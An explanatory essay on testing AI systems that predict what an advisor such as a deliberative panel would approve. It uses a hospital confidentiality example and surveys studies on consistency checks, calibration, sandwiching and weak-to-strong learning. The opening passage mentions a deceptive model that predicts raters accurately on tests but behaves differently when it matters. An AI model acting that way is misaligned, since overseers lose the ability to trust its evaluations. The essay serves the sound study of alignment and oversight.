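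Safety researchers often divide errors differently, into failures of outer and inner alignment. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* defines outer alignment as whether we would like a model that really pursued its training objective, and inner alignment as whether training produces a model that does pursue it. Endorsement and specification errors are failures of outer alignment. An inner failure can be worse than an ordinary estimation error, because a deceptive model could predict raters' judgments accurately on every test and behave differently when it mattered. Held-out ratings would miss this, so the measured estimation error could understate the real one.

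### Judgments people reach later

The ideal advisor can't rate test cases, but real people can rate them again after more thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict these slower judgments. Volunteers judged either whether one quantity was larger than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs more than 50,000 kg, or whether a politician's statement was true. For the quantities, they gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. For the statements, they had longer and could search the web. The study collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

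The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best method, trained on fast and slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, trained mostly on fast judgments | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The gains over a constant guess were small, and Evans and colleagues considered their dataset a poor test because the slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. In the last row, a predictor that knew every answer and assumed people would find it did worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people with a few extra minutes are often unsure or wrong. So a system can be right about the world and still have a large estimation error about its advisor.

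A better test would use patients' ratings from the day they request secrecy and from a month later. The hospital could train the system on 300 patients and have it predict the later ratings of another 100. If ratings change by 0.15 on average over the month, repeating the early rating would give an average error of 0.15, so the system has to do better than that. If patients asked twice in the same week give ratings that differ by 0.08 on average, the system's error shouldn't be expected to fall much below 0.08.

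Comparing immediate ratings with later ones during training also helps to find specification error. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, users' satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while the value of their choices fell, for restaurant and course advice as well as shopping. Developers who see this pattern know that the ratings are at fault, however accurately the system predicts them.

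For groups, the closest equivalent to a later judgment is a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the procedure, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. The second poll estimates what the public would think with more time and information, so it can serve as a modest substitute for an informed panel.

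Developers may want to simulate such a panel. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real participants' records. Among real participants who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at first and 59.2% did after the final session. Among simulated citizens, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and support after debate ranged from 31% to 49%. Simulated citizens who could not see anyone else's contributions ended with similar levels of support to those who debated.

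The simulation was simpler than the real event, since each citizen had only five recorded attributes and three rounds of discussion. But the result is a clear warning against using simulated reflection to check a system that predicts reflection. Jang and colleagues also found that all six models could state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. A test on past judgments may therefore measure memory, so the hospital should use judgments people make after the model's training data ends.

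### Consistency and calibration

Some mistakes can be detected without any rating to compare against. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the check can't identify which. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't affect who should win, but the program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

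The hospital could use several rules like this. Listing the options in a different order shouldn't change the panel's estimated ratings. If the daughter's own health were at risk, the estimate for telling her shouldn't fall. And if the system estimates 0.85 for the patient and 0.50 for the panel, it should estimate 0.675 for a composite that weights them equally.

A system could pass all of these checks and still always overrate silence. Consistency tests can establish only that choices conform to a stated standard, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes explicit. Developers can also train for consistency without improving judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels, using the model's own judgments of which arguments were better. After training,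 reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on difficult dilemmas in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it heard the same dispute from each side, it sided with the teller both times about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

Inconsistency is more useful for finding cases where the system should ask. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 moral scenarios and nearly 30,000 altered versions. The verdicts that flipped tended to be ones where a model had already given different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The assistant could therefore ask itself about the diagnosis twenty times and consult the patient if the answers differed.

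A calibration check compares the system's estimates with actual ratings over many cases. If raters give an average of 0.84 to the options that the system scored between 0.80 and 0.90, the system is well calibrated in that range. The hospital should repeat the check on winning options alone, because selection error inflates their estimates.

A well-calibrated system is calibrated only to the stand-in, and its calibration doesn't show why it agrees with the raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that reward models can pick the better answer for the wrong reasons, and that the best models scored only about 0.4 on a measure of agreement with people's reasons. A system that predicted silence because patients usually prefer it, without taking into account that this patient's daughter was about to move abroad, would seem accurate until it met an unusual case.

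### Experts who check assisted non-experts

Researchers can test an assisted overseer with sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three roles in sandwiching. A non-expert supervises a model that knows more than they do, and an expert who could judge the work properly checks the result only at the end. The test measures how close the assisted non-expert comes to the standard that expert supervision would reach.

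In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got a different result. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model answered three of the four correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time.

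Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Accepting all of its answers would have given 75%. Those who first read arguments for both answers reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and did better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that people had done worse on factual questions if they talked to the model for more than one turn. Participants may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that would stop helping once a model knew everything they did.

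A sandwiching test should therefore include a comparison with plain deference. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, simulated non-experts specified 37 websites by answering simple questions about one part at a time, and another model scored how many of the intended requirements the plan included. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method scored 0.554, 54% higher than free conversation (0.359). But a coding tool using the same model scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 0.618, free conversation 0.565 and no conversation 0.597. The method scored highest with both models, but its lead over no conversation was smaller than 54%.

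For the diagnosis case, the hospital needs experts on what the panel would approve rather than on what is right. It could convene a real panel for several days to rate 100 cases. Volunteers with an hour and an AI helper would then predict the panel's ratings, and the hospital would compare their predictions with those of volunteers working alone and of the helper alone. It should plant mistakes in the helper's advice on 25 of the cases, because an overseer who goes wrong whenever the helper does adds nothing.

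Sometimes no single expert can judge a whole case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only to mark options that are definitely wrong. Suppose each case has one right option and three wrong ones, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A system that is right with probability A picks the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/3. If it does so in 5% of cases, A is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. In practice, specialists will tend to rule out the most obviously wrong options, which systems seldom choose, so the estimate would be too high.

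### Learning from a weaker teacher

Sandwiching only works while somebody can still check the answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what might happen after that by using a small model in place of humans and training a much larger model on its error-filled answers. In this setting, known as weak-to-strong generalization, the larger model often outperformed the smaller one but didn't do as well as it would have with correct answers. This is encouraging because it means a strong system need not copy all of its overseer's mistakes.

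*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) shows that a strong model allowed to fit weak supervision too closely, with unlimited data, converges to the weak supervisor's performance. In the error equation, estimation error falls to zero and specification error remains in full. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) adds that mixing two sources of training data won't generally give the right answer if both are biased. So the hospital couldn't expect to correct for hurried patients' errors by adding data from hurried nurses.

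A more promising approach is to discard ratings that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers was correct, then trained the student on the most trusted answers. The table gives the student's accuracy for two pairs of models.

| | Multiple-choice knowledge | Competition mathematics |
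|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 4.3% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% |
| Trained on the teacher's answers, unfiltered | 86.0% | 26.0% |
| Trained on the most trusted answers | 87.1% | 26.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 87.0% | 27.4% |

The filter needed correct answers from a related set of questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Its confidence was off by 0.03 on average for the knowledge questions, but by 0.14 on one set of mathematics problems. For the hospital, this might mean learning which raters to trust from cases with known outcomes and applying that to cases without them, where the filter is least reliable.

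Wen, Qiu and colleagues have since had AI agents work on the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Methods are scored from 0, for a student no better than its teacher, to 1, for one as good as a student trained on correct answers. One task was to judge which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers reached 0.23 on it after seven days of adjusting earlier methods, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see their scores, which depended on hidden correct answers, and no such answers exist for the advisor's approval in the cases that matter most.

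These results complicate the advice to reduce every error. Suppose hurried raters give silence 0.70 when the chosen panel would give it 0.50. A system estimates 0.55 because it has learned from other sources how informed people judge. Its estimation error of −0.15 offsets most of the raters' +0.20 error, leaving it 0.05 above the panel. If developers respond to the system's disagreement with the raters by training it to match them, they remove the estimation error but widen the gap from the panel to 0.20.

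### Correcting one part at a time

In some cases, the two-part design helps because people can correct the advisor and the predictions separately. If tests show that the system overestimates the panel's approval of silence when a patient has adult children, developers can collect 500 more ratings of such cases without changing the panel's description. If people decide that a composite advisor should give the patient less weight, they can change w without retraining, provided the system already predicts both advisors well. With an ordinary reward model trained on pooled ratings, they would have to hire different raters and start again.

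Switching the hospital to a new advisor fails when the system has hardly seen that advisor. If the developers collected 5,000 ratings from patients and only 50 from panels, replacing the patient with the panel may remove an endorsement error but create a larger estimation error. In amplification, there may be no separate part to replace, because when T is the procedure itself, better helpers also change the standard.

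Better predictions can also undermine an endorsement. Suppose patients chose the panel after seeing its verdicts in fifty sample cases, and the system that produced those verdicts overrated silence by 0.35. They may have liked the panel because it seemed to respect secrets. Once developers fix the predictions, the assistant starts urging patients to tell their families, which nobody has agreed to. The hospital should then show people the corrected verdicts and ask whether they still endorse the panel.

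Two changes that each leave a verdict unchanged can also reverse it together. With w at 0.5, the composite advisor scores silence 0.675 and urging 0.75. At a yearly review, the hospital raises w to 0.6, and silence rises to 0.71 while urging falls to 0.74, so the assistant still urges the patient to tell her daughter. Meanwhile, the developers install a new predictor that scores silence 0.05 higher. They test it with the old weight, where silence reaches only 0.725 and urging still wins. With both changes, silence scores 0.76 and the assistant keeps the secret, although neither team saw the verdict change in its tests. The hospital therefore has to test the exact combination it is about to use, as well as each change separately, on the same cases each time.
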